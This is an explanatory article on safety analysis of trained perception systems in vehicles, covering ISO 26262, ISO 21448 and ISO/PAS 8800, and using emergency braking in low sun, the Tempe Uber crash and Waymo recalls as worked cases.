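# Hazard analysis for learned perception when failure modes are not known in advance

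## How a perception component can cause harm when nothing has broken

Hazard analysis is the part of safety engineering in which engineers work out, before a machine goes into use, how it could injure someone and what would have to happen first. For most of its history, the causes they looked for were faults, such as a stuck valve, a relay welded shut, or a programming error. Engineers list such faults, trace what each would cause, and guard against the ones that could injure someone.

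Autonomous vehicles and robots do not fit this picture well. They depend on a perception component, which turns data from cameras, radar or laser scanners into statements about the surroundings, such as "car, 60 metres ahead, standing still". Engineers now rarely write the rules for this by hand, and instead use examples to train a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers. Such a network can fail to report a car even when the hardware works and the software runs exactly as built. The resulting danger often depends on circumstances that nobody anticipated.

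### An emergency brake in low sun

Automatic emergency braking is a convenient example because it is common and does only one thing. The US Code of Federal Regulations, in *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, defines it as a system that detects an imminent collision with vehicles, objects or road users in or near the car's path and controls the brakes to avoid or soften the collision. Suppose a car with such a system is travelling at 80 km/h on a winter afternoon, with the sun just above the road ahead, and another car is stopped in its lane.

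The regulation requires a car to stop for a standing vehicle without the driver's help at speeds of up to 80 km/h. At that speed, the test run begins 111 metres away, five seconds from impact. A hard stop at 8 m/s² takes about 31 metres (the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration). The car must therefore be braking hard at least 1.4 seconds before it would hit the vehicle, which leaves about 3.6 seconds for everything that has to happen first.

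A camera behind the windscreen takes perhaps thirty images a second. Each image goes to the detector, a trained network that returns a list of boxes, each with a label such as "car" and a score between 0 and 1. Software discards the boxes that score below a threshold. A tracker then links the remaining boxes from image to image, estimates each object's position and speed, and drops anything that appears only once, since a single box is often spurious. The planner compares the tracked objects with the car's own path, computes the time to collision, and requests braking when that time gets too short. The brake controller then builds up pressure. The planner never receives the image, so if the tracker passes it an empty list, it won't request braking, whatever is on the road.

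In low sun, glare makes the back of the standing car look pale, with hardly any edge against the road. The score drops from 0.9 to, say, 0.2. No box passes the threshold, so the tracker has nothing to link, and the approaching car continues at 80 km/h. This is a miss, which means that an object is present and the component does not report it. A late detection is a milder form of miss. If the first usable box arrives with 20 metres to go, full braking still reduces the impact speed to about 47 km/h.

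Misses of this kind happen on real roads. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) examined nine crashes, one of them fatal, involving Teslas that were using the company's camera-only driver assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. In some of these crashes, the system lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). Tesla's analysis was that a later update to its software for recognising a degraded view might have affected three of the nine. The inquiry was still under way in October 2026 and covered an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026).

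In the reverse case, a false alarm, the component reports an object that is not there. The car brakes hard on a clear road, and a following vehicle may hit it. In May 2026 Hyundai recalled more than 421,000 vehicles whose front camera software could set off the brakes too early. The company had received 376 reports, four of which described a following vehicle running into the braking one, with four alleged injuries, according to Fox Business' *Hyundai recalls over 421,000 vehicles to fix software bug causing unexpected braking* (2026). In an inquiry into Honda models, NHTSA counted 475 reports, three crashes and eight injuries. Drivers of those cars complained of braking with no apparent obstruction in their path.

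Adjusting the score threshold trades misses against false alarms. Lowering it will let the system detect some of the cars it missed in the glare, but will also make it brake for more shadows. *Hyundai Santa Cruz and Tucson Recall* (2026) quotes Hyundai's explanation for the recall, that the camera logic was "conservatively tuned" to detect impending frontal crashes.

In the third kind of error, the detector finds the car but puts it in the wrong place. If the software keeps overestimating the distance by a fifth, the planner starts its hard stop with 26 metres left instead of the 31 it needs, and the vehicle hits the car at about 33 km/h. A sideways error can put the standing car in the next lane, so the brakes stay off, or put a car from the next lane in the vehicle's own path, so the brakes come on. The truck maker Paccar recalled more than 6,000 trucks for the second problem. Land Line's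 *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo* explains that the radar software failed to save its settings and fell back on a default that put the radar farther to the left than its real mounting point, so objects in the left lane could trigger the brakes. That was an ordinary software fault, but a camera network can produce the same position error without any fault.

A car can pass every official test run without meeting the low sun in the example. The eCFR text excludes daylight runs toward or away from the sun when it is less than 15 degrees above the horizon and less than 25 degrees to the side of the car's axis. It also keeps the test car from passing under overhead structures, although truck drivers have complained of false braking set off by the shadow of an overpass, according to Land Line's *NHTSA*. The regulation covers lighter vehicles, but the camera problem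 is much the same. There are sensible reasons to hold test conditions steady, but current systems have trouble even within those conditions. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main compliance deadline from 2029 to 2031, and CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that the agency cited tests in which current systems struggled at high speed and in low light.

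### How a detector learns, and what nobody wrote down

To build a detector, engineers collect a large number of road images and have people draw a box around each car, pedestrian and cyclist and name it. A training program runs the network on an image, compares the network's boxes with the human ones, and computes a number, the loss, that grows with the disagreement. It then shifts each of the network's adjustable numbers, the weights, a little in the direction that makes the loss smaller. In symbols, training looks for weights w that make the average

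(1/N) Σ L(f_w(x_i), y_i)

small, where x_i is the i-th image, y_i its human annotation, f_w the network with weights w, and L the loss. After many passes over the images the engineers freeze the weights and put the network in the car.

No one defines a car at any point in this procedure. An engineer can require a brake controller to "reach 8 m/s² within 0.3 seconds of the demand" and test the product against that requirement. Nobody can write an equivalent requirement for "car" in terms of pixel values that covers a hatchback from behind, a van half hidden by a lorry, a saloon on a trailer and a wreck on its side. If someone could, there would be little need to train anything. The annotated images serve as the specification instead, but they are only a sample of what appears on the road.

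Engineers can set a target for how often the component should be right. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) does this for a learned component that judges whether a vehicle is on a road its automation was designed for. It requires at least 99 percent correct classifications and no more than one false classification in ten hours of operation. This requirement is useful and testable, but it only limits the error rate. A reviewer cannot inspect the network to find which images will make up the remaining one percent, because a requirement cannot be traced to particular weights as it can to lines of code in conventional software.

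A network has to extrapolate to conditions missing from its training data. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, name biased and incomplete training data among the inherent limits of such systems, and describe unpredictable reactions to new events and inconsistent behaviour on similar inputs. Low sun can cause both problems, because few training images may contain it and a small change in the angle of the light may determine whether the network detects an object.

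Such weaknesses survive training because training minimises an average loss over all the images. A condition that appears in one image in a thousand has about a thousandth of the weight in that average, so the network can do badly on it and still score very well. The usual test on images held back from training can miss the same weaknesses if those images come from the same collection.

The errors are therefore rare on average but recur under particular conditions, because a frozen network always produces the same boxes for the same image, apart from rounding differences. In an invented example, one in a hundred approaches to a stationary car happens in low sun, and the detector misses the car in 10 percent of those approaches and 0.01 percent of the others. The overall miss rate is only about 0.11 percent, but low sun accounts for about nine-tenths of the misses. The tracker does not help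 much, because ten consecutive images span a third of a second and look almost alike, so whatever hides the car in the first will probably hide it in the tenth. If the detector instead missed one image in ten independently at random, ten misses in a row would occur only once in ten billion times.

The Tesla crashes are consistent with this pattern but do not prove it. Nine crashes among an estimated 2.4 million vehicles is a small number, though NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting. The agency also chose these crashes because visibility was poor, so they cannot show how much worse the system performs in glare than in clear weather. That comparison requires miles driven and performance by condition. NHTSA asks Tesla for both in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), along with, among other things, the greatest distance at which the system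 detects objects in clear air, fog, smoke and direct sunlight.

### Hazard, risk and fault

Safety engineers use "harm", "risk" and "hazard" in a narrow sense. The most important definitions for cars come from ISO 26262, the international standard on functional safety, and the Korean glossary page *ISO 26262 용어* reproduces several of them. Harm is physical injury or damage to people's health. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and the term applies to the behaviour of the whole vehicle. Braking without cause is a hazard, but an object missing from the perception component's output is only a possible cause of one.

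A fault is an abnormal condition in a part, such as a cracked solder joint or a wrong line of code. It may lead to a failure, in which the part stops doing what its designers intended. A fault can exist for years without causing a failure. Some faults arise at random as hardware ages, while systematic faults are in the design from the start.

*Road vehicles — Functional safety* (ISO, 2018), the vocabulary part of ISO 26262, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Engineers start the analysis at the level of the vehicle and rate each hazardous event on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening, survival uncertain). Exposure, the probability of being in the situation concerned, runs from E1 (very low) to E4 (high). Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). A table converts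 the three ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A, the least strict, to D. Combinations below A are marked QM, for quality management, meaning that a company's normal quality processes are enough. When all three ratings are 1 or above, the result depends only on their sum. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything less gives QM.

Two hazards of the emergency brake might receive very different ratings. Hard braking without cause in dense traffic might rate S2, E4 and C3, since the driver behind has little time to react, which makes it ASIL C. Failure to brake for a standing car might rate S3, because people can die at 80 km/h, but E2, because an unbraked approach to a standing car is uncommon, and C1, because the driver can usually brake. Those ratings add up to six, which makes it QM. Another team could argue for other ratings, particularly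 for exposure and controllability.

Once the levels are set, the engineers write a safety goal for each rated hazard and work to control the faults that could violate it. They add checksums to the camera data, test the memory while the car runs, review the code, and perhaps run every computation on two processors in lockstep, comparing the results each cycle.

### Why the analysis comes out clean

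The car in the low-sun crash hit the back of another car, although none of the faults listed above had occurred. The camera delivered images within its specification, and the checksums matched. The memory held the right weights. Both processors computed the network and produced the same empty list of detected objects. The code did what the design document describes.

ISO 26262 is limited by design, and its 2011 edition states that it "does not address the nominal performance" of electronic systems (ISO, 2011). The companion standard ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022), covers functional insufficiencies, which are shortcomings of specification or performance in a system that has no fault. Its introduction states that the ISO 26262 series "assumes that the intended functionality is safe" and addresses deviations from it.

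ISO keeps separate measures for functional insufficiencies, such as those of a detector trained on too few sunset images, although it allows that they could be read as systematic faults, which the old method covers. Separate measures make practical sense because controlling a fault requires a correct state to compare with. Paccar's radar had a correct mounting position and the software held a wrong one, so a technician could see the difference. For the pale smear in the sunlight, the car has no stored correct answer for the network's computation to deviate from. The Hyundai recall is a borderline case, since Fox Business reported a software bug where Hyundai described a choice of tuning.

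Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm argue that engineers commonly take a QM rating to mean that a component is harmless, and then leave it out of further safety analysis. In their example of hands-off motorway driving, a learned component wrongly places the car on the motorway when it is on a similar road nearby. The system offers the hands-off mode, the driver accepts, and a miscalculated path takes the car out of its lane and into another vehicle. Under ISO 26262, they rate the event S2 for severity, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability, which totals six and gives QM. They add in their table that the driver is responsible for activating the function only where it belongs. ISO 21448 does not consider exposure at this step, and it requires an assessment of the remaining risk because severity and controllability are both above zero.

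The argument holds, but Abbaspour and colleagues sometimes state it too broadly. They write that hazards with a severity *or* a controllability of 1 have no counterpart under ISO 26262, yet their own table gives ASIL B to a hazard with S3, E4 and C1. The claim is true only when both ratings are 1. They also assume that the remaining risk in their example exceeds the acceptable level, so the example shows that a QM component can create a serious hazard, but not how often this happens.

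The C1 rating is the weak point for the emergency brake because it assumes that the driver will brake, while the US regulation is meant to reduce deaths and injuries in crashes where drivers do not brake or brake too weakly. One can argue that a miss leaves such a driver no worse off than in a car without the function, and this seems right for an attentive driver who keeps the emergency brake as a backup. The argument gets weaker as people come to rely on the system. In its letter to Tesla, NHTSA writes that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired the system, or that they were responsible for stepping in.

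A vehicle with no driver lacks this defence, so controllability becomes C3, the ratings for the same miss add up to eight, and the hazard moves from QM to ASIL B. The engineers would then apply stricter fault control to the camera, the processors and the code, but the network would still miss the standing car whenever the sun was low.

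## What counts as a functional insufficiency and a triggering condition

In ISO 21448 terms, the low-sun crash required both a functional insufficiency and a triggering condition. The functional insufficiency was a permanent weakness in the detector, and the triggering condition was the position of the sun, which turned that weakness into dangerous behaviour. Engineers can remove the weakness by changing the design, or they can switch the function off when the sun is low.

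### Insufficient specification and insufficient performance

ISO recognises two kinds of functional insufficiency. An insufficiency of specification means that the engineers asked for the wrong thing or left something out. ISO's example, in the 2021 draft of the standard, is a system that cannot handle uncommon road signs because its specification has gaps. An insufficiency of performance, which the draft calls a "performance limitation", means that the requirement is sound but some part of the system cannot meet it. For example, a camera may lack the contrast to show a pale car against a bright sky. ISO also mentions the optical properties of the windscreen, so the weak part need not be electronic.

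A crash caused by a missed detection in low sun can count as an insufficiency of specification or of performance, depending on what the manufacturer required. If the manufacturer took its requirements from the US test procedure, which leaves out runs towards a very low sun, the specification has a gap, because customers will drive on winter afternoons. If it required detection at every angle of the sun and the network fell short, the insufficiency is one of performance, and the manufacturer's own tests could have exposed it. A gap in the specification is harder to find, because a test derived from the same specification will have the same gap.

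Whether something counts as a functional insufficiency or a triggering condition depends on what the vehicle does. According to notes in the draft, a functional insufficiency leads to hazardous behaviour by definition, and engineers may call a weakness a "potential" functional insufficiency until someone has established that link. If a detector confuses vans with minibuses but the car brakes correctly for both, the confusion is not a functional insufficiency in this sense. Triggering conditions also depend on the vehicle, since low sun does not affect a car that relies on radar alone. Engineers therefore have to find weaknesses and triggers in pairs, which is one reason a list of either is hard to complete.

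### From scenario to harm

The standard's causal chain runs as follows:

scenario containing a triggering condition → functional insufficiency → hazardous behaviour of the vehicle → harm

A scenario is a sequence of scenes linked by actions and events, such as a traffic light turning green. In the low-sun case, the scenario is the approach to a stationary car, and the triggering condition is the glare. The detector's weakness then makes it output an empty list of objects, and the hazardous behaviour is the car's failure to brake. Harm follows only if the driver also fails to brake and the collision injures someone.

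Each step has a probability. In the earlier invented example, one approach in a hundred was in low sun, and the detector missed the car in 10 percent of those. If the driver also fails to react in one case out of twenty, the car hits the standing vehicle because of low sun in 1/100 × 1/10 × 1/20, or one in 20,000 approaches. Engineers can reduce any of the three factors by restricting where the function operates, retraining the detector or keeping the driver attentive. But the calculation covers only low sun. If the detector also fails on polished tankers and nobody has thought of that, the total leaves out those collisions, and engineers cannot tell this from the calculation.

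### The four scenario areas

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they lead to hazardous behaviour and whether the developers know about them.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: a standing car in clear daylight | Area 2: a standing car in low sun, once engineers have found the problem |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: an odd situation that nobody considered and the car handles well | Area 3: a situation that nobody considered and the car handles badly |

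The aim is to shrink Areas 2 and 3 until the remaining risk is acceptable. A dangerous scenario moves from Area 3 to Area 2 when a test drive, simulation or crash reveals it. It leaves Area 2 when engineers change the design to handle it or restrict the vehicle from entering it. A successful search will make Area 2 grow at first, which readers of a progress report may mistake for a setback.

The size of an area in this picture does not measure risk, because one common scenario can matter more than a thousand very rare ones. Safe scenarios can also become hazardous. For example, retraining a detector to cope with glare changes the weights it uses for every other image, which may make a previously safe scenario hazardous without anyone noticing.

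"Known" is also less definite than it appears in the table. A manufacturer may list low sun but not low sun on a wet road behind a white trailer. People outside the company may also know about a trigger, as did the truck drivers who complained about braking under the shadows of overpasses.

### Faults, edge cases, unusual inputs, attacks and misuse

Engineers often loosely use several related terms that overlap with these two. Of these, "fault" is the easiest to distinguish. A cracked lens is a fault in the camera, while dew on an undamaged lens is a condition of the scenario. One crash can involve both a fault and a functional insufficiency.

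An edge case is a rare or extreme situation, but rarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for a triggering condition. Low sun can be a triggering condition even though it occurs on every clear evening, and a car may cope well with an escaped horse. Calling triggering conditions edge cases can lead a team to give low priority to an ordinary condition that the system handles badly.

An out-of-distribution input differs statistically from the examples a network was trained on. Such inputs are a common source of errors, but a network can also handle them correctly, and it can fail on familiar ones. For example, a detector trained on thousands of images of dark-clothed pedestrians at night may still miss many of them because they are hard to see. A triggering condition can also act on software that was never trained, such as a hand-written rule for choosing a speed.

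Attacks are harder to classify. ISO assigns those that exploit a vehicle's security vulnerabilities to a different standard, ISO/SAE 21434. But suppose a sticker on a stop sign makes the network read it as a speed limit sign. Many engineers would call this an attack if someone designed the sticker to have that effect, whereas an advertisement that happened to have the same effect would be a triggering condition. The network has the same weakness in both cases, and fixing it would help with both, so a strict division of work between the safety and security teams could leave nobody responsible for it.

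The ISO draft covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, which it divides into direct and indirect. Direct misuse can lead straight to hazardous behaviour, as when a driver believes that a function is on when it is off, and the draft counts it as a possible triggering condition. Indirect misuse, such as not watching the road, stops the driver from controlling the system's hazardous behaviour. The draft excludes deliberate "feature abuse", such as using a dummy hand to fool a sensor that checks for hands on the wheel, even when it is predictable.

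### Is a gap in the training data a systematic fault?

Engineers disagree about whether a detector has a systematic fault if it misses cars at sunset because its training set had too few sunset images. There is a good case that it does. Like an ordinary programming error, the flaw is present from the start of production, exists in every copy, produces the same error whenever the same input recurs, and can be removed only by changing the design.

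The case against is that there is no correct state to deviate from, as with the pale smear in the sunlight. If nobody required a certain number of sunset images, the people who collected the data followed their instructions and the training program worked as intended, so a reviewer would find no error in the code or the training log.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), classifies problems by how the system behaves. It adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctions of an AI system and extends ISO 21448 for functional insufficiencies, adding a model of their causes. It also gives datasets their own life cycle, which includes a safety analysis, requirements, verification and validation. Under this scheme, the missing sunsets are most naturally a cause of a functional insufficiency, and the dataset is the place to look for that cause. The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 had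 already listed insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms as a separate item within its scope, which the 2021 draft did not.

If a network misses cars at sunset, the classification of the failure depends on what was in the requirements. If they demanded 10,000 sunset images and a script dropped half of them, the failure comes from an ordinary systematic fault, which a check against the requirement will catch. If there was no such requirement, the specification was insufficient. If all 10,000 images were there and the network still misses the cars, its performance is insufficient. Adding a line to the requirements can therefore move the same gap from one category to another, so the label matters less than whether anyone considered sunsets at all. The ISO 26262 methods for controlling systematic faults work well once someone has identified a condition such as sunset, but they are poor at identifying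 such conditions.

### The Tempe crash

Accidents usually involve more than one weakness. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing as a self-driving car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* that the road was dry and lit by street lamps.

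The system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to Smart Cities Dive's report on the board's findings. At 40 mph (64 km/h), the car was then about 100 metres away from her, and a hard stop from that speed takes about 20 metres. A test that only counted detected objects would have recorded a success.

The system detected her but did not classify her as a pedestrian, and it kept changing its label for her. With each change it reset the tracking, according to *Blind Spot*, an account of the crash from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Without a history of her positions, the software could not work out that she was moving into the car's path. At 1.5 seconds before impact, she was partly in the car's lane, and the system planned to steer around her, treating her as a stationary obstacle. Moments later, the laser scanner's data indicated a moving bicycle on a collision course,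 and the system abandoned the plan.

The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 21 metres from the pedestrian. Uber's developers had disabled its emergency steering and braking because these were known to behave erratically, so the car began to slow gradually and alerted the operator a second later. By a rough calculation that allows 0.3 seconds for the brakes to build up pressure, braking hard as soon as the system recognised the emergency would have cut the impact speed to about 18 mph.

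The triggering condition was a person with a bicycle crossing away from a crosswalk, which is not unusual on a city street. The unstable label looks like an insufficiency of performance. Most of the other problems were insufficiencies of specification. The developers had made no provision for people crossing outside a crosswalk, their tracker discarded an object's history when its label changed, and they had switched off the emergency manoeuvre without an adequate substitute. As far as these accounts show, the software did what its developers designed it to do.

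The operator, the last safeguard, was watching a video on a mobile device, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019). Less than five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of safety drivers in each test car to one. Her inattention fits the pattern of indirect misuse because it did not cause the car's behaviour but left nobody to correct it.

Uber told the board that its later software would have identified the woman correctly and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The claim is plausible, but it concerns a crash that the engineers had already studied in detail. It shows that they could handle one scenario once it was in Area 2, but it gives little information about Area 3.

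### Flood water and a hidden police officer

Two recalls by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, also involve cars that had detected the relevant condition. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected floodwater that was potentially too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles and lists 100 percent of them as having the defect. A functional insufficiency is present in every vehicle that runs the same software, whereas bad soldering would normally affect only some of the circuit boards in a batch.

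The filing's section on the cause is blank. The defect description is of a car that "may slow but not stop" on higher-speed roads after detecting such water, which suggests that the problem was the rule for turning a detection into an action. It is also possible that the perception component reported the water correctly but its depth estimate was too uncertain to justify a stop. Waymo needs a better driving rule in the first case and better depth estimates in the second.

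On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to exclude "additional operating conditions" with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. The word "additional" suggests that some restrictions were already in place. If so, Waymo already knew that flooding was a hazard but may not have known how the car would respond to this kind of flooded road. The restriction reduces how often a car meets the scenario but does not change its response, which is why Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed the report.

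Waymo's recall over manual traffic control, announced in November 2026, stems from a collision on 8 May at a junction where police officers were directing traffic by hand. The car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Crossing traffic then blocked its view of the officer, the junction appeared clear, and the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. This account comes from AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, which retells the filing. In Waymo's shorter account, in The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, the car also followed an officer's directions until something hid the officer.

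An image-by-image test would find little wrong with the perception here, because the officer was not visible and a detector that reported no officer was correct. The system apparently lacked a rule, which human drivers take for granted, that an instruction to stop stays in force until someone withdraws it. On this reading, the insufficiency is in the specification, and the triggering condition was the passing traffic. An earlier Waymo recall concerned a similar sequence, in which cars stopped for a school bus and set off again before the bus had switched off its lights or retracted its stop arm, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

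### The pedestrian behind the parked car

Sometimes a hazard cannot be detected until it is too late to avoid it. In a hypothetical case from *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025), an automated vehicle drives along a straight inner-city street beside a row of parked vehicles, and a pedestrian between two of them is about to step out.

Their analysis starts with what the vehicle does, before considering its causes. The hazardous behaviour is following the lane too fast to brake in time, the hazardous event is the collision with the pedestrian, and the safety goal is to prevent collisions with vulnerable road users. The vehicle cannot correctly predict the behaviour of hidden pedestrians because its specification does not include occluded areas, which are parts of the street that the sensors cannot see and that may contain someone. The triggering condition is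 a pedestrian in such an area.

A better detector of visible pedestrians cannot solve the problem of a pedestrian who appears from between parked cars. Suppose the pedestrian appears 12 metres ahead and the vehicle needs half a second before it brakes hard. From 30 km/h it stops in about 8.5 metres. From 50 km/h it needs about 19 metres and hits the pedestrian at roughly 38 km/h, even if the detector is perfect. The vehicle has to slow down because of the parked cars, before a pedestrian is visible, so it must represent the space between them as a place where somebody could be.

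Nolte and colleagues propose adding occlusions to the vehicle's model of the world and requiring it to respond to occluded road users. They therefore also require the training set to contain labelled occluded areas. This data requirement comes from analysing driving behaviour, and a team that examined only the detector's errors on its existing labels would have had no reason to write it. The case is an illustration without risk ratings or tests, and it does not show how much labelled occlusion would be enough.

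In a similar collision in January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. By Waymo's account in Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026), the car detected the child immediately and slowed from 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo argues that an attentive human driver would have hit the child harder, which may well be true but does not settle whether 17 mph was the right speed beside that SUV. NHTSA opened an investigation on 28 January and recorded one injury (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026).

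### Can perception be analysed apart from planning?

There are practical reasons to try to separate insufficiencies in perception from those in planning. One company may supply the camera and its network while another writes the planner, and a component with a defined output is easier to test than a whole car in traffic. ISO 21448 gives separate guidance on insufficiencies in planning algorithms and in sensors, and it includes separate steps for verifying sensing and planning before the integrated system is verified.

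A perception error is dangerous only through what the planner does with it. Missing a car in a distant lane may not matter, and a pedestrian died in Tempe even though the system had detected them. Even a manufacturer may find it hard to tell perception errors from planning errors afterwards. In an earlier recall over vehicles driving into freeway construction zones, Waymo attributed the behaviour to wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone" (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026).

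Nolte and colleagues therefore recommend that engineers analyse the vehicle's behaviour first and then split the causes among faults, sensor limits, AI performance and specification. They also argue that current standards separate AI problems from other problems too sharply, since a missing concept of occlusion would be just as dangerous in a planner written entirely by hand. Their argument is convincing for gaps in the specification but weaker for the low-sun miss, where the specification may be clear and the weakness lies in millions of learned weights.

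Perception can still be analysed on its own if someone first works out what the planner needs from it, including information about things that are not objects, such as hidden areas and instructions that remain in force. ISO/PAS 8800 starts from these system-level requirements, but Nolte and colleagues criticise it for giving no specific method for tracing them to the AI component. Without that link, nobody can tell how often a car will hit a pedestrian from a supplier's statement that its network detects 99 percent of them.

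## What the safety standards require

A manufacturer that follows ISO 21448 has to keep evidence of how it looked for functional insufficiencies, how much risk it decided to accept, and why it thought the vehicle was ready for the road. The standard divides this work into Clauses 5 to 13, and engineers return to Clause 5 after any change to the design.

| Clause | Evidence the manufacturer must have | What ISO leaves open |
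|---|---|---|
| 5. Specification and design | A description of the function, its design and its known weaknesses | How much the function should attempt |
| 6. Hazards | The vehicle's possible hazardous behaviours, the harm they could do, and an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk | The level of risk that is acceptable |
| 7. Insufficiencies and triggering conditions | The weaknesses and triggers found, and a judgement of the system's response to them | The method of analysis |
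| 8. Modifications | Design changes or restrictions, and an updated specification | Whether to improve the function or restrict it |
| 9. Test strategy | The chosen tests, their targets, and the reasons for both | How much testing is enough |
| 10. Known scenarios | Test results for sensing, planning, actuation and the whole system, and an evaluation of the remaining risk | The pass marks |
| 11. Unknown scenarios | Validation results and an evaluation of the remaining risk | Where and how to look |
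| 12. Release | A reviewed argument and a recommendation on release | What makes an argument convincing |
| 13. Operation | A process for monitoring vehicles in the field and resolving problems | How much field data to collect |

### Once round the loop

For the emergency brake, the engineers start Clause 6 by listing what the car could do wrong, such as braking on a clear road. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains that engineers may drop a hazardous behaviour if every hazard it could cause is either harmless or controllable in general. Unintended braking stays on the list because a driver behind cannot always avoid the collision. The engineers must also consider conditions outside the operational design domain, since customers may drive there.

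The engineers then need an acceptance criterion. ISO lists several principles for choosing one and allows others. They can reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable (ALARP), limit it in relation to the lowest natural death rate in the population (minimum endogenous mortality, or MEM), require the function to prevent more harm than it causes (positive risk balance), or require it to be at least as safe as a comparable existing system (GAMAB, from the French). In ISO's worked example, the emergency brake must not brake unintentionally more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions.

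The choice of principle can decide whether a product passes. Suppose a brake prevents 100 collisions a year and causes 50. Its risk balance is positive, but it fails GAMAB if a comparable brake already on the market prevents as many collisions and causes only 10.

Engineers should identify conditions such as low sun during the analysis in Clause 7 of ISO 21448. They look for weaknesses in the sensors, planning software and actuators, and consider how people might misuse the function. The standard offers guidance on methods in an annex but does not prescribe one. It cannot guarantee a complete list of these conditions, and a reviewer who has never thought of polished tankers will not notice that they are missing.

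Once the engineers have found the low-sun problem, Clause 8 covers the remedies. They can change the design, restrict the function, or have the car hand control to the driver, though a robotaxi has no driver to take over. They then add the chosen remedies to the specification and repeat the analysis.

ISO gives the least help on testing. Betschinske and colleagues quote its demand for "sufficient coverage of the relevant scenario space" and note that engineers have not agreed on how much testing this takes. *ISO 21448 SOTIF*, a commentary from the automotive standards association ASAM, criticises a committee draft for its lack of advice on combining simulation with test tracks and real roads. The 2022 edition still leaves the choice of methods to the manufacturer.

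The hardest requirement, in Clause 11, is that the manufacturer must show that the risk from scenarios nobody has identified also meets the acceptance criterion. Passing tests cannot show this on its own, so ISO recommends exploring real traffic and running test fleets for long periods. ISO added Clause 13, on operation, when it replaced its 2019 specification with the full standard. Under this clause, the manufacturer must use field data to check, for example, whether its risk estimate at release was accurate.

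### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for a trained network

ISO/PAS 8800 applies once the vehicle-level analysis has produced a safety requirement for the trained part. It focuses on turning that requirement into something a team can train and test a network against, and does not cover hazard analysis. ISO issues a publicly available specification (PAS) faster than a full standard and with less consensus behind it.

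The engineers first define the input space, the range of inputs the network should handle. They then refine the safety requirement until they can trace each part to either something the vehicle needs or a possible cause of an insufficiency. Abbaspour and colleagues add that the requirements should cover insufficiencies discovered in operation. The dataset requirements must trace back to the safety requirements, and the engineers must find the cause of any gap in the data.

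Hawkins (2025) works through the process for a stop-sign detector on British roads in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*. He sits on the British committee that mirrors the ISO work. His vehicle analysis sets how many stop signs the car may miss in 1,000 miles. He converts this limit into a requirement that the network detect a stop sign in its correct place in 95 percent of the frames in which one is within 80 metres. Two more requirements limit false detections and position errors.

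People who train detectors do not usually measure performance in missed signs or metres. Hawkins therefore combines the three requirements into one on mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that reflects how many objects the detector finds, how many of its reports are correct and how well its boxes fit. The score must stay at or above 0.90 across set ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs. The data requirement therefore calls for images of every viable combination of these conditions.

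Some of the original purpose can get lost at each step. If the 95 percent requirement is an average over all signs, a detector could satisfy it while missing every frame of one sign in twenty, and glare tends to cause this kind of error. For false detections, the requirement is that 99 percent of frames be correct. At thirty frames a second, that permits as many as 18 false frames a minute, so the vehicle depends on later software to filter them out.

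The data requirement is also more demanding than it looks. Three of the six features have four settings and the other three have three, which gives 1,728 combinations. The example dataset has 43 classes of sign, so one image of each combination for each class would take about 74,000 images, and the dataset has about 52,000. Some combinations cannot occur, and Hawkins removed signs that Britain does not use and merged some rare classes. Even so, heavy rain was underrepresented, and he filled the gap with synthetic images.

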